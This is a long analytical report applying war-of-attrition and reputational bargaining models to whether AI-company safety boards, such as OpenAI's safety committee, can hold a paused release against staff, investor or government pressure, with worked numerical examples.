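# When a safety-motivated decision body can credibly withstand brinkmanship

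## The parties, the threats and what it means to hold out

Brinkmanship is the practice of pressing a demand by raising the risk of an outcome that both sides want to avoid. The word dates from the Cold War, and much of the theory concerns nuclear powers, but unions, investors and governments practise it too. Boards, regulators and safety teams face it when they take a position that causes losses in order to prevent harm. When a board dismisses a chief executive it no longer trusts, or a regulator blocks a product, staff who lose by the decision may threaten to walk out and investors may threaten to withdraw their money. The body must then keep to its decision or give way. Whether it can hold out, and whether others believe beforehand that it will, depends on factors that economists and political scientists have studied for decades, mainly in strikes and wars.

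### The body and its stakeholders

A safety-motivated decision body is a board, regulator, company leadership or team that can block or impose something and does so mainly to prevent harm. Many groups that worry about safety don't meet this definition because they can only advise. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has both kinds of group. According to OpenAI (2025), its Safety Advisory Group evaluates risks and makes recommendations to the leadership, while the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company has resolved its safety concerns.

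That committee is about the clearest example in the AI industry. When Delaware's attorney general agreed in October 2025 not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, the conditions included the committee's power to halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also lists a requirement that the company's directors consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found board-level risk oversight at only three of twelve AI developers. In most cases, the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead.

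A formal power can fail under pressure, and nobody outside OpenAI has seen this one put under much. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, said in Fortune (2025) that it can "request delays of model releases", which is milder than halting them. He later testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring. So the committee has used its power, but the public record contains no case of it doing so against resistance. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to supporting their oversight. Both could matter in a long dispute over what a model's tests show.

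A stakeholder is anyone whose cooperation, money or permission the body or its organisation needs, such as staff, investors, a government or, for a regulator, the companies it oversees. To concede is to give the other side what it demanded. A body has held out if its decision stays in force and the body keeps its authority over that decision.

### What stakeholders can threaten

Staff can withhold their labour, which is a severe threat where an organisation's value lies mostly in what its people know, and a competitor may gain whatever the organisation loses. Investors, lenders and customers can withhold money, which usually takes longer to do harm because an organisation can live off its cash for a while. A regulated company can refuse to operate in a market, in the hope that the users and politicians who would miss its product will press the regulator to give way. A government, or sometimes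 a well-funded private party, can inflict legal or political punishment, such as a lawsuit, an exclusion from contracts or a new law that cuts the body's powers. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, an AI company, in 2026 for refusing to permit the use of its technology for autonomous weapons, and that a federal judge ruled the designation unlawful in August.

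Punishing and withholding differ in how much the party doing them loses. Staff who leave lose their jobs, and a company that quits a country loses its sales there, so anyone who threatens to withhold something has to be able to do without the relationship. A party's outside option is what it can get if it stops dealing with the other altogether, and a good one makes a threat to leave much easier to believe. A government that punishes a company may lose little, and taxpayers will bear most of the loss.

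A threat or commitment is credible if others expect the party that made it to carry it out. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1960) noted that credibility may depend on what the threatener would lose or risk by doing so. He used the word "threat" only for an act that the threatener would plainly prefer not to perform if it came to that. If the speaker would have good reason to do it anyway, "warning" is the better word. For example, two employees might sign a letter promising to leave unless the board backs down. The one who already has a better offer is giving a warning, while the one with a mortgage and no other offer is making a threat. The board can't tell them apart by their signatures, so it has to guess how many signers are of each kind.

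A decision body may be better placed after it has acted than while it is still deliberating, partly because of who has to move next. Stakeholders who hear of a decision beforehand can try to deter it with a threat they need not carry out unless the board goes ahead. Once the board has announced the decision, they have to compel a reversal, which, as Schelling observed of such threats, often means administering the punishment until the other side gives in. Stakeholders would generally have to hurt the organisation for some time, and themselves with it.

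Brinkmanship adds an element of chance. Schelling defines it as the deliberate creation of a recognisable risk of war, "a risk that one does not completely control". Few people who sign a resignation letter want the company to collapse, but once most of the staff have signed, rivals start recruiting and customers start looking for other suppliers, and no signatory can stop either.

### How a dispute can end

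The stakeholder may concede, in which case the staff stay, the investors keep paying, or the company keeps selling under the new rule. The body may concede and withdraw its decision. The two may compromise, for instance on a shorter pause or a release with extra safeguards. Or someone may remove or bypass the body, even if none of its members have changed their minds. Shareholders can vote a board out, and a legislature can rewrite a regulator's mandate. Bypassing the body is less visible and may only require classifying the decision as outside its authority. Not For Private Gain criticizes OpenAI for never publicly explaining how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell which decisions the committee can veto.

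Real cases don't always fit under just one of these. In November 2023, OpenAI's board reinstated the chief executive it had dismissed and lost most of its members in the same settlement. Other disputes never become visible. Schelling pointed out that a successful strike may be one that never takes place, because the employer gives in to the prospect of it. Disputes must also stay hidden when everyone knows a board will not give in, so nobody threatens it, or when a board drops a plan at the first sign of objection from staff. Publicly reported disputes are therefore a skewed sample of who can hold out against whom.

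None of these endings shows who was right. Whether a body can hold its position is a separate question from whether it should, and this report addresses only the first. People confuse the two when they take a board's defeat as proof that its worry was foolish, or assume that a board with a well-founded worry will win. A board can also hold out for a mistaken reason if its opponents have nowhere else to go.

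The two questions are connected in one respect. How long a body is willing to hold out depends on how much harm it believes it is preventing, and it may be wrong about that. In Schelling's sense, a party wins if it gains by its own values, whether or not it does better than its adversary. A safety board that outlasts its staff has probably lost in this sense if they then rebuild the same product at a less careful rival.

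### What strikes have in common with these disputes

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics defines a strike as a temporary refusal to work by a group of employees who want to press a demand, express a grievance or object to contract terms. A lockout is a temporary refusal by management to let employees work, typically during a labour dispute. In both, two sides that need each other stop cooperating, and both lose something each day. A board at odds with its staff is in much the same position. Strikes are also easier to study, because governments have recorded them in large numbers since the nineteenth century, while nobody has done the same for boardroom disputes.

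It is puzzling that such disputes happen at all. The economist John Kennan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why are there strikes?* (2007), observed that if a theory could predict when a strike would occur and how it would end, the parties could agree to that outcome in advance and avoid the cost. Instead "the pie shrinks as the employer and the workers argue" over how to divide it. The political scientist Fearon raised the same problem for states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). However a war ends, both sides would have done better to accept that result without fighting.

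Kennan's passage credits the economist John Hicks with two possible answers: the union may be protecting a reputation for toughness, or one side may know something the other does not. Cramton and Tracy (2002), in *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes*, built a model on private information. In it, a firm that can afford high wages would rather settle early than lose production, while a less profitable firm prefers to sit through a dispute and pay lower wages. Merely claiming to be unable to pay would not persuade the union, since every firm would do it. Enduring a stoppage does, because it is expensive for a profitable firm to fake. Safety disputes also involve plenty of hidden information. The staff may not know how alarming the board finds the test results, and the board does not know how many people would actually leave.

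Another family of models treats a strike as a war of attrition, in which both sides bear losses every day and the first to concede loses the prize. Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas (2020), in *Why Are There Strikes?*, think this captures the essential character of strikes as contests of endurance. Each side's endurance can change during a strike. Cramton and Tracy note that firms run down their inventories, unions run down their strike funds, and some strikers find temporary jobs. Unions can also apply pressure before a walkout. They often keep working under the expired contract but do only what it requires, and discontented staff at a company in a safety dispute could do the same.

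### Where the comparison is weak

A safety body often cannot split the difference with the other side, as a union and an employer can when they disagree over wages. A board cannot partly dismiss a chief executive, and releasing a dangerous product to only half the customers may still do most of the damage. Some scholars have criticised models of attrition because they assume the winner takes everything, which leaves no room for compromise. Chun and colleagues reply that some labour disputes really are like that, especially those over whether an employer will recognise a union. Safety disputes often resemble recognition disputes more than pay disputes.

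Fearon doubted that many issues are indivisible by nature, because most have several dimensions and the parties can usually add a side-payment or link one issue to another. A pause can be shorter, and a release can go to fewer users. But the other side is limited in what it can offer, because a board that may consider only its mission cannot take money in exchange for a risk to the public. The board could perhaps accept a larger testing budget or a firmer veto over the next release.

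The people who decide to hold out may not be the ones who lose most by it. Strikers go without wages, whereas directors who pause a product may lose little themselves while the organisation loses revenue and the staff see their shares fall. Fearon mentions a similar gap in war, where leaders may enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Directors who lose little personally can hold out more easily, but this also gives their opponents a grievance and a reason to replace them instead of waiting for them to tire. The holding cost, meaning what a side loses for each unit of time that the dispute goes on, therefore has to be defined carefully when the side is a board. It could be what the directors lose personally, or what the organisation and its mission lose, insofar as the directors care about them.

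A pay dispute is mostly about money that one side gains and the other gives up. In a safety dispute, much of the benefit at stake goes to people outside the dispute whom the product might hurt. A body that cares about them may value winning very highly and hold out far longer than its own interests would suggest. The other side cannot easily check that motive and may suspect a struggle for control. Delay can also harm outsiders if the product would have helped them.

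Some employees share boards' concern for outsiders. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to describe staff who no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful models, and who fear that executives will put profit first. Such employees might threaten to resign to obtain a pause.

Strikes and lockouts are also temporary by definition, and strikers mean to return. An employee who resigns and joins a competitor has taken the outside option, and may be hard to win back even if the board later gives in. The period between the threat and the departures is the part that resembles a strike, because everyone still has a job but little normal work gets done.

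### A paused release

Suppose a company's board has the authority to block product releases. Shortly before a major release, tests suggest the product could cause serious harm, and the board pauses the release until engineers fix the fault. Most of the staff think the board is overreacting and sign a letter saying they will resign unless it lifts the pause.

The staff revolt against the pause is invented, but other parts of this scenario resemble real events. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI paused some training and evaluation work in 2026 when a forthcoming model approached a critical level of hacking ability, and that it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company may hold back "even when it costs us".

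While the dispute lasts, the company forgoes sales and risks losing people it would struggle to replace. The staff risk their jobs and the value of any shares they hold, which is likely to fall as the dispute goes on. The board wants to prevent harm by holding the product back until it is safe. The staff want the release, any income and standing it brings them, and perhaps a say in how the company makes such decisions in future. Only some of them have offers from a rival. The board does not know how many would leave, and the staff do not know how long the board would keep refusing as people left.

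## How a war of attrition decides who gives in

The war of attrition is a model from biology. Many animals settle disputes over territory or mates without fighting, by displaying at each other until one retreats. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, asked how long each animal should persist. Economists later applied the model to strikes, price wars and lobbying.

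Each side bears its holding cost every day until one concedes and the other takes the prize, so the winner bears it for as many days as the loser. Each side can only wait or concede, so the model leaves out staff who join a competitor.

The prize is the difference between winning and losing, which is often much less than the value of the thing in dispute. In Maynard Smith's example, a bird that fails to hold a territory has to breed in a worse one, so the prize is the difference in value between the two territories. In the paused release, the staff's prize is what they gain from releasing now instead of after the repair, and the board's prize is the harm that the pause prevents.

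No fixed waiting time can be stable. If every animal gave up after ten minutes, one that stayed for eleven would always win. If they all stayed so long that waiting lost them more than half the prize's value, they would come out behind on average, and an animal that left at once would do better. Maynard Smith found that in the stable pattern, animals give up at unpredictable times, and the chance of giving up in the next minute is the same however long the contest has lasted.

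Maynard Smith also considered whether a contestant should announce how long it means to stay. If contestants lose nothing by making an announcement, they will all say they will stay forever. Truthful announcements don't help either, because an opponent can ignore the long ones and outwait the short ones. He cites a study of Siamese fighting fish in which eventual winners and losers behaved alike until close to the end.

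### When each side knows the other's prize and cost

Suppose each side knows both prizes and both holding costs. An equilibrium is a pair of plans such that neither side could do better by changing its own plan alone. To find one in which both sides keep fighting, take a side that is deciding whether to wait a little longer. Waiting costs it its holding cost. The possible gain is the prize, multiplied by the other side's concession rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the other side concedes, given that it has not yet done so. If the cost is greater than this expected gain, the side should concede now, and if it is smaller, the side should certainly wait. Only when the two are equal is it willing to do either, and therefore hard to predict:

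holding cost = prize × the other side's concession rate

It follows that each side's concession rate equals the *other* side's holding cost divided by the *other* side's prize.

Suppose that in the paused release the board's prize is 100 and it loses 5 a week by holding out, while the staff's prize is 40 and they lose 8 a week. The staff then concede at a rate of 5/100, or 0.05 a week, and the board at a rate of 8/40, or 0.20 a week. The dispute therefore ends at a combined rate of 0.25 a week and lasts four weeks on average, although about one in seven such disputes would last more than eight. The board gives in first with probability 0.20/0.25, or 80%.

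The board has more to win and loses less by waiting, yet it gives in first four times out of five. If its prize rises to 200, the staff's concession rate falls to 0.025 and the board gives in first 89% of the time. Neither side gains anything on average. With the original prize of 100, the board wins a fifth of the time, which is worth 20, and loses 5 a week for an average of four weeks, which is also 20. The staff's expected winnings and losses are both 32.

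The staff have little to win, and waiting hurts them a lot, so they keep fighting only if the board is likely to give in soon. In any equilibrium where they keep fighting, the board must therefore be conceding quickly. The 80% is more a condition for such weak opponents to stay in the fight than a consequence of the board's strength.

Many theorists distrust this equilibrium. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls it "quirky" and notes that Lewis Kornhauser and his co-authors found it troubling because they thought the weaker side should concede immediately.

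In some equilibria, one side gives in immediately. If the staff are sure that the board will never give in, their best plan is to concede on the first day. The board then loses nothing by planning to hold out forever, because it never has to carry out that plan. But there is also an equilibrium in which everyone expects the board to concede on the first day, and it does. The payoffs alone don't determine which equilibrium occurs.

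Maynard Smith showed that an irrelevant difference between the contestants can settle a war of attrition. He describes an experiment in which the zoologist Hans Kummer left a male hamadryas baboon with an unfamiliar female for fifteen minutes while a second male watched. When Kummer let the second male in, the newcomer did not challenge the first. Kummer later reversed the males' roles with another female, and again the male who arrived first kept her. Boards and staff may well have similar conventions. If the best-known earlier dispute ended with the directors backing down, both sides may expect the same next time, and that expectation could be enough to make the directors back down again.

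### When each side knows only its own position

In most real disputes, neither side knows the other's payoffs. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, studied contestants who know the value of their own prize but only the probability distribution of their opponent's. Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly*, similarly assumed that each of two competing firms knows only its own costs.

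When each side concedes depends on v, its prize divided by its holding cost, which is a length of time. The board's prize is worth 20 weeks of waiting (100 divided by 5) and the staff's is worth 5 weeks (40 divided by 8). Let F(v) be the probability that a side's figure is v or lower, and f(v) the density, so that f(v)dv is the probability of a figure between v and v + dv. Suppose both sides follow the same rule T(v), the time at which a side with figure v concedes, and that sides with higher figures hold out longer.

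Now take a side with figure v at the moment when it should concede. Opponents with lower figures have already gone, so the share who remain is 1 − F(v). If the side waits for a further short time dt, it will see off the opponents with figures between v and v + dv. The chance that it is facing one of these is f(v)dv/(1 − F(v)), and winning is worth v. The extra wait costs dt, because v is already in units of waiting time. At the right moment to stop, the expected gain equals the cost, so v f(v)dv/(1 − F(v)) = dt. Dividing by dv gives the rule:

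T'(v) = v f(v) / (1 − F(v))

T'(v) is the rate at which the time a side should hold out increases with its figure. If figures are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, then f(v) = 1 and F(v) = v, and integrating T'(v) from 0 gives T(v) = −v − ln(1 − v).

| Figure (v) | Longest time it will hold out | Chance of winning | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 20% | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 50% | 0.13 |
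| 0.8 | 0.81 | 80% | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 90% | 0.41 |
| 0.99 | 3.62 | 99% | 0.49 |

A stronger side, meaning one with a bigger prize or smaller losses from waiting, now holds out longer, wins more often and gains more on average. The time it will hold out rises steeply near the top of the range. A side whose prize is worth 0.9 holds out about seven times as long as one whose prize is worth 0.5. It is willing to continue until it has spent 1.40, though most of its opponents give in long before then. Spending more than the prize is worth is rational because the side can't recover what it has already spent and can still win the whole prize.

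Using the same numbers for the paused release, suppose each side now believes that the other's figure could be anything from 0 to 25 weeks. The staff, whose figure is 5 weeks, will hold out for about four days. The board, whose figure is 20 weeks, would have held out for about 20 weeks, so it wins for certain, whereas it lost 80% of the time in the earlier calculation.

The reversal happens because, when values are private, neither side has to be indifferent between holding out and giving in. When values are known, the board's chance of folding has to be just high enough to keep the staff in the contest. With private values, each side has its own best moment to stop, and the staff are uncertain because they don't know what kind of board they face. Each side learns about the other by waiting. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, each firm becomes more pessimistic about its rival as time passes,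 since a rival with high costs would have left by now. A board three weeks into a staff revolt should likewise infer that its staff are unusually determined.

### Why a small chance of never yielding matters

The rule T(v) isn't the only equilibrium. Nalebuff and Riley proved that there is a continuum of others in which one side is aggressive and the other passive, even if both sides' figures come from the same distribution. A board might hold out much longer than staff with the same figure, merely because everyone expects boards to. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, distinguish two forms of this multiplicity. Roughly, if some contestants care almost nothing about the prize, theory doesn't determine how aggressive one side is relative to the other. If every contestant cares at least a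 certain amount, it doesn't determine how many on one side give in at the very start.

Only one equilibrium remains if, as Nalebuff and Riley supposed, there is a small probability that an animal will become enraged and fight to the death. Later models call such a player a committed type. Without committed types, a side with a very high figure might wait for any length of time, because a few more opponents are always about to give in. Lopsided pairs of plans can then go on indefinitely, with no final date at which one of them would stop making sense.

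If the opponent might be a committed type, who never yields, there is a final date by which every ordinary side gives in. As ordinary opponents drop out, those who remain are increasingly likely to be committed, until even the keenest ordinary side should give in. The final date must be the same for both sides. If all ordinary staff would give in by week 30, for example, no ordinary board would plan to wait until week 40, because any staff still holding out after week 30 would never yield. Working back from the shared final date leaves only one equilibrium, which is symmetric if the sides look alike beforehand. With figures spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a 1% chance of a committed type, the final date is about 3.65. A smaller chance makes the date later but does not eliminate it.

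Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero first argued that this works only if there is an upper limit to how much anyone could value the prize. Their proof contradicted this claim, and they conclude in an appendix note that a single equilibrium survives for all distributions.

Other changes to the model have the same effect. A firm may have no reason to leave because it is profitable even while sharing the market. Or holding out may require costly preparation. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) gives the example of a company that has to build up inventory or arrange a line of credit before a price war. Myatt interprets all such changes as making extreme threats costly. In the plain model, a weak side can threaten to hold out forever at no cost, because the opponent gives in before the threat has to be carried out. If there is some chance that the opponent won't give in, only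 a side with a lot to win can afford to make that threat.

### Laboratory tests

People may not behave like this, since few work out differential equations during a dispute. Laboratory experiments can test directly whether they do, because the experimenter sets each side's prize and cost, which are hidden in a real strike.

In *War of Attrition*, Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010) ran 3,800 contests based on Fudenberg and Tirole's model, with nearly 200 participants. Two randomly paired people shared a market in which each earned 100 points a second, and whoever was left alone in it earned 400. Each had a private cost of staying, and could leave at any time but not come back. Each second, the round had a 1% chance of ending. The researchers analysed the later rounds to focus on experienced players. In those rounds, the person with the higher cost left first in 76% of pairs and the person with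 the lower cost in 18%. In the rest, the round ended before either left. When the costs were far apart, the higher-cost player left first almost every time. The median difference between actual and predicted exit times was zero.

Oprea and colleagues also varied how likely a player was to have costs so low that leaving would never make sense. When such players were more common, contests ended sooner, as the theory predicts. It made no detectable difference whether staying meant suffering a loss or missing a gain elsewhere. If that carries over to organisations, a board that forgoes revenue should hold out about as long as one that spends the same amount.

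In an earlier experiment, people gave up sooner than predicted. Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008), in *Less fighting than expected*, had 282 participants compete for prizes of 100 over 24 rounds. Each knew their own cost per second and the range of the other's, for instance from 2.2 to 4.4. In the main version, a clock ran on the screen and losses mounted every second. People with higher costs gave up earlier, as predicted, but participants held out for about 18% less time than predicted, and the two sides together spent about 21% less. Their behavior didn't move closer to the prediction with practice.

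When participants instead had to set their limit in advance, holding time fell short by only about 8%, which could have been chance, though combined spending was still 11% too low. Risk aversion would make people give up early, but it should have done so equally in both versions. Watching the losses mount may itself wear people down. If so, a board should decide before the dispute begins how long it will hold out, although this is a lot to infer from students playing for small sums.

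The theory predicts behavior less well when players know each other's costs. Oprea and colleagues report an experiment by Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman in which three players each waited for another to volunteer. The player who should have given in immediately did so only 41% of the time, not much more than the one in three expected by chance. So the experiments support the link between strength and endurance when positions are private, but give little support to the idea that a visibly weaker side will recognize its weakness and concede at once.

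### When one side looks stronger from the start

Both experiments with private costs gave the two sides the same range of possible costs, but boards and their staff seldom look so alike from outside. Myatt asked what happens when people believe beforehand that one side is probably stronger. He found that as the chance of a committed type shrinks towards zero, the side that *looks* weaker concedes at once, regardless of its actual strength and even if its true prize is higher.

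*The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* (Myatt, 2025) finds that even small differences in perceived strength can end the contest quickly. A side's strength depends mostly on how likely others think it is that the side values the prize extremely highly, not on their average estimate of that value, so greater uncertainty about a side tends to make it stronger. Suppose the board is confident that the prize is worth between 5 and 15 weeks of waiting to its staff, while the staff think it is probably worth about 8 weeks to the board but can't rule out 50. The board is then the stronger side in Myatt's sense, because only it could plausibly hold out for a very long time.

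This reasoning depends on committed types being very rare. Myatt's earlier paper shows that if they are uncommon but not very rare, the side that looks weaker gives in quickly but not instantly, and sides that look almost equally strong still fight.

Attrition can disappear even when neither side has private information. *The Absence of Attrition in a War of Attrition under Complete Information* (Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon, 2021) models two firms in a market whose conditions fluctuate. The firms are identical except that one has a better outside option. Each has a threshold, a level of market conditions below which it would leave if it knew that its rival never would. An equilibrium with attrition would require both firms to be undecided about leaving under the same conditions, but each is undecided only below its own threshold, and their thresholds differ. One firm therefore leaves without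 a contest as soon as conditions reach its threshold, however small the fluctuations or the difference in outside options.

When the firms' outside options differ only modestly, there is a second equilibrium in which the firm with the worse option leaves first. The result also depends on a technical restriction on how firms may randomise. *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (2022) drops this restriction and constructs an equilibrium in which unequal firms fight on. It is therefore safer to conclude that attrition between sides known to be unequal is fragile than that it is impossible.

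Yet sides that are obviously unequal do fight long contests. Agastya and McAfee (2006), in *Continuing Wars of Attrition*, mention the browser war between Microsoft and Netscape and the American war in Vietnam, and ask why the weaker side doesn't concede immediately. In their model, a side wins the war only by winning a series of battles, and it can choose how hard to fight each one. A side that expects to lose would still rather lose later, so it has a reason to contest the first battle. The war can also end in a draw if the two sides reach a position from which neither finds it worthwhile to advance. Disputes with boards often come in stages too, from a private objection to an open letter and then the first resignations. Staff who doubt they can win outright may still fight the early stages, so a board shouldn't take early resistance as proof that they will fight the last one.

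### What a safety body should change

A safety body that wants to hold its position could try to change its prize (the value it places on winning), what it loses by holding out, or what others know about either. The prize is the hardest to change, because an honest body can't raise its estimate of the harm at will. But it can publish the test results that worry it. This shows the staff how much the body thinks is at stake, and may persuade some of them that an early release is worth less than they thought, which lowers their prize.

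Reducing the holding cost is more practical, and halving it has exactly the same effect on v as doubling the prize. A weaker board than the one above, with a prize of 50 and a cost of 5 a week, has a v of 10 weeks. If v could lie anywhere from 0 to 25 weeks, this board would hold out for just under three weeks and win 40% of the time. Halving its cost would raise its v to 20 weeks, and it would then hold out for about twenty weeks and win 80% of the time. A company might reduce its holding cost by keeping cash in reserve, training people to cover for those who leave, or making sure that its other products can stay on sale during a pause.

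The calculation with known values implies instead that a board with lower costs will lose more often. Few boards should act on that result, because it relies on an equilibrium in which a visibly weaker side fights on, expecting the stronger one to give in. The experiments with private costs also found that lower costs help.

If the board keeps its reserves secret, they help it only by letting it outlast the staff in a dispute, whereas staff who know about them beforehand may never start one. So a board should usually make its preparations visible before it announces a controversial decision. It needn't reveal exactly how long it could last. On Myatt's account, it does better to leave open the possibility that it could last a very long time, and revealing the date its money runs out would be particularly damaging.

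The board achieves little by merely saying that it will hold out because, as Maynard Smith argued, a weak board would say the same. Myatt points out that players have an incentive to work on appearing strong instead of becoming stronger. The staff know this too, and will discount anything that a bluffing board could have done just as easily.

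## How a reputation for never yielding changes the contest

Weak boards tend to give in as a dispute goes on, so a board can become more believable just by continuing to refuse. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) worked out what happens when both sides know this and try to exploit it.

In the model, two sides must divide something valuable. Each side is either committed or flexible. A committed side demands a fixed share and never accepts less, while a flexible side concedes when that is better for it than holding out. Each side knows only its own type. A side's reputation is the probability that the other side assigns to it being committed.

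A flexible side does best to imitate a committed one, by making the same demand and refusing to budge. If it softens the demand, it reveals that it is flexible, and its opponent has reason to wait for further concessions. Abreu and Gul proved that when both sides can make offers frequently, the first to reveal its flexibility might as well have conceded everything. The order in which they make offers therefore doesn't matter, and the negotiation becomes a war of attrition.

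### How fast each side concedes

Suppose the winner gets a share a of the total, the loser gets 1 − a, and neither gets anything until one concedes. Both discount the future at a rate r, so delaying a settlement by a short time dt reduces its value by a fraction r·dt. In the paused release, a might be 0.75, so the winner would get three quarters of what a functioning company is worth to the two sides, and the loser would still get a quarter.

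As in the basic war of attrition, the board's concession rate, λ, must make the staff's holding cost equal to their expected gain from waiting. Flexible staff who wait lose r(1 − a) per unit of time, because they could have collected 1 − a already. Their prize is a − (1 − a), or 2a − 1. Setting r(1 − a) equal to λ(2a − 1) gives the board's rate:

λ = r(1 − a) / (2a − 1)

The staff concede at the same rate, because the board faces the same choice. With a = 0.75 and a discount rate of r = 1 a week, each side concedes at a rate of 0.5 a week. That discount rate is much too high for most companies, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. At 0.1 a week, all the times below would be ten times longer and the probabilities would not change.

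)

A side's reputation grows as it holds out because only flexible players drop out. If a side started with reputation z, the chance that it is still holding out after t weeks is e^(−λt). Committed players account for z of that total, so the side's reputation has risen to z/e^(−λt) = z·e^(λt).

### Why the less reputable side must often give in at the start

Suppose the staff think there is a 2% chance that the board is committed, and the board thinks there is a 10% chance that the staff are. If both reputations grow at a rate of 0.5 a week, the staff's would reach certainty after 4.6 weeks and the board's after 7.8.

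Abreu and Gul showed that both sides' reputations for never yielding must reach certainty at the same moment, which is the shared final date of the earlier models. If the staff's reputation reached certainty first, a flexible board would concede at once, and flexible staff who had planned to concede just before that moment would wait for the board to do so. They would then no longer be conceding at the steady rate needed to bring their reputation to certainty.

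The payoffs fix the concession rates, so the board can't catch up later. It can only catch up at the start. If a board concedes immediately with probability p, one that doesn't do so sees its reputation jump from 0.02 to 0.02/(1 − p). For this to equal the staff's 0.10, p must be 0.80. In general:

probability of conceding at once = 1 − (lower reputation / higher reputation)

The board gives in immediately 80% of the time. If it doesn't, the two sides are evenly matched and the contest can last up to 4.6 weeks, though only 14% of these contests last more than two weeks. If both sides are still holding out after 4.6 weeks, both are committed and the dispute never ends. The chance of that is 0.02 × 0.10, or one in 500.

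Overall, the staff win about nine disputes in ten. Flexible staff get 0.65 of the total on average, while a flexible board gets 0.25, the same amount it would get by surrendering on the first day.

### Patience and smaller demands

When the two sides differ in patience, each side's concession rate depends on the *other's* discount rate, because that concession rate has to keep the other side willing to wait. Levin (2006), in notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, gives the formula for this case. The side that would reach certainty later concedes at once with probability 1 − x·y^(−k), where x is its own reputation, y is its opponent's, and k is its own concession rate divided by its opponent's. In the table, the staff's discount rate stays at 1 a week while the board's varies.

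| Board's discount rate (per week) | Side that may give in at once | Probability | Longest contest if either side is flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Board | 94% | 2.3 weeks |
| 1 | Board | 80% | 4.6 weeks |
| 0.75 | Board | 57% | 6.1 weeks |
| 0.5 | Staff | 29% | 7.8 weeks |
| 0.25 | Staff | 73% | 7.8 weeks |

In the fourth row, the board gains the advantage because it is twice as patient as its staff, although they start with five times its reputation. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) explain in their survey, *Reputational Bargaining*, that the outcome depends directly on patience but only on the logarithms of starting reputations. Patience therefore matters most when committed types are rare. If both reputations were a hundred times smaller, the staff would give in at once 93% of the time instead of 29%.

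Boards may have an advantage that the model leaves out. The product stays off the market while the two sides argue about a pause, so the board is already getting part of what it wants.

Asking for less also helps. If the board in the original example demanded 60% instead of 75%, its chance of conceding at once would fall from 80% to 20%. The staff would get 40% by conceding instead of 25%, so they would lose more by waiting. A board might ask for less by proposing a shorter pause, as long as it still prevents the harm.

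### One board, several opponents

A board at odds with its staff may also be in a dispute with investors or a government, and each will watch how the board treats the others. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026), in *Reputational Spillovers*, model a central player with two opponents who see every concession. The central player is either committed in both disputes or flexible in both.

If the board concedes to one opponent, the other learns that the board is flexible. The other will then wait, so the board immediately concedes to it as well, which settles both disputes.

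If a board faces two opponents at once instead of in two separate disputes, no one's expected payoff changes unless one opponent has a stronger reputation for never yielding than both the board and the other opponent. A board whose reputation is at least as strong as each opponent's therefore does equally well either way.

Suppose the board (reputation 0.02) is in a dispute with the staff (0.10), and a government (0.30) enters a second dispute with the board over equal stakes. If the disputes were separate, the board would immediately concede to the government with probability 93% and to the staff with probability 80%. When they are linked, it immediately concedes to both with probability 88%. Linking the disputes therefore hurts the government and helps the staff. The board's expected payoff doesn't change, because it was already no higher than the payoff from surrendering.

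A board with a middling reputation has more to lose from having its disputes linked. Suppose the perceived probability of never yielding is 0.05 for the board, 0.02 for the staff and 0.20 for the government. In separate disputes, the staff would give in to the board immediately 60% of the time. When the disputes are linked, the staff never give in at the start, and the board immediately concedes to both opponents 21% of the time. The board's expected total falls from 0.80 to 0.50, while the staff's rises from 0.25 to 0.35.

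The strongest opponent can wait at first, leaving the board to contend with the weaker one, the staff. Every week of waiting now delays both settlements, but a concession by the staff would give the board only one of them. The board is therefore willing to wait only if the staff concede faster than they would if theirs were the only dispute, twice as fast if the two disputes are equally valuable. Staff who hold out then also build their reputation faster, and the board may need to concede at the start to keep up.

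The problem gets worse as the other dispute becomes more important. If the dispute with the government were worth three times as much as the one with the staff, the board would give in to both at once 56% of the time. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser expect the same when a firm faces two unions, and they expect the smaller union to gain most when the firm's bigger dispute is with the larger union.

The paper also includes one numerical example with three opponents, the closest match to a board facing a government, investors and staff together. The winner of each dispute gets 70%, and the central player concedes to everyone at once with a probability of about 33%.

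| Player | Reputation | Expected payoff in separate disputes | Expected payoff in linked disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest opponent | 0.50 | 0.516 | 0.397 |
| Middle opponent | 0.40 | 0.470 | 0.449 |
| Weakest opponent | 0.20 | 0.300 | 0.432 |
| Central player | 0.23 | 0.952 | 0.900 |

Only the weakest opponent gains. If the staff look the least determined of the three, they may benefit most from the board's other troubles.

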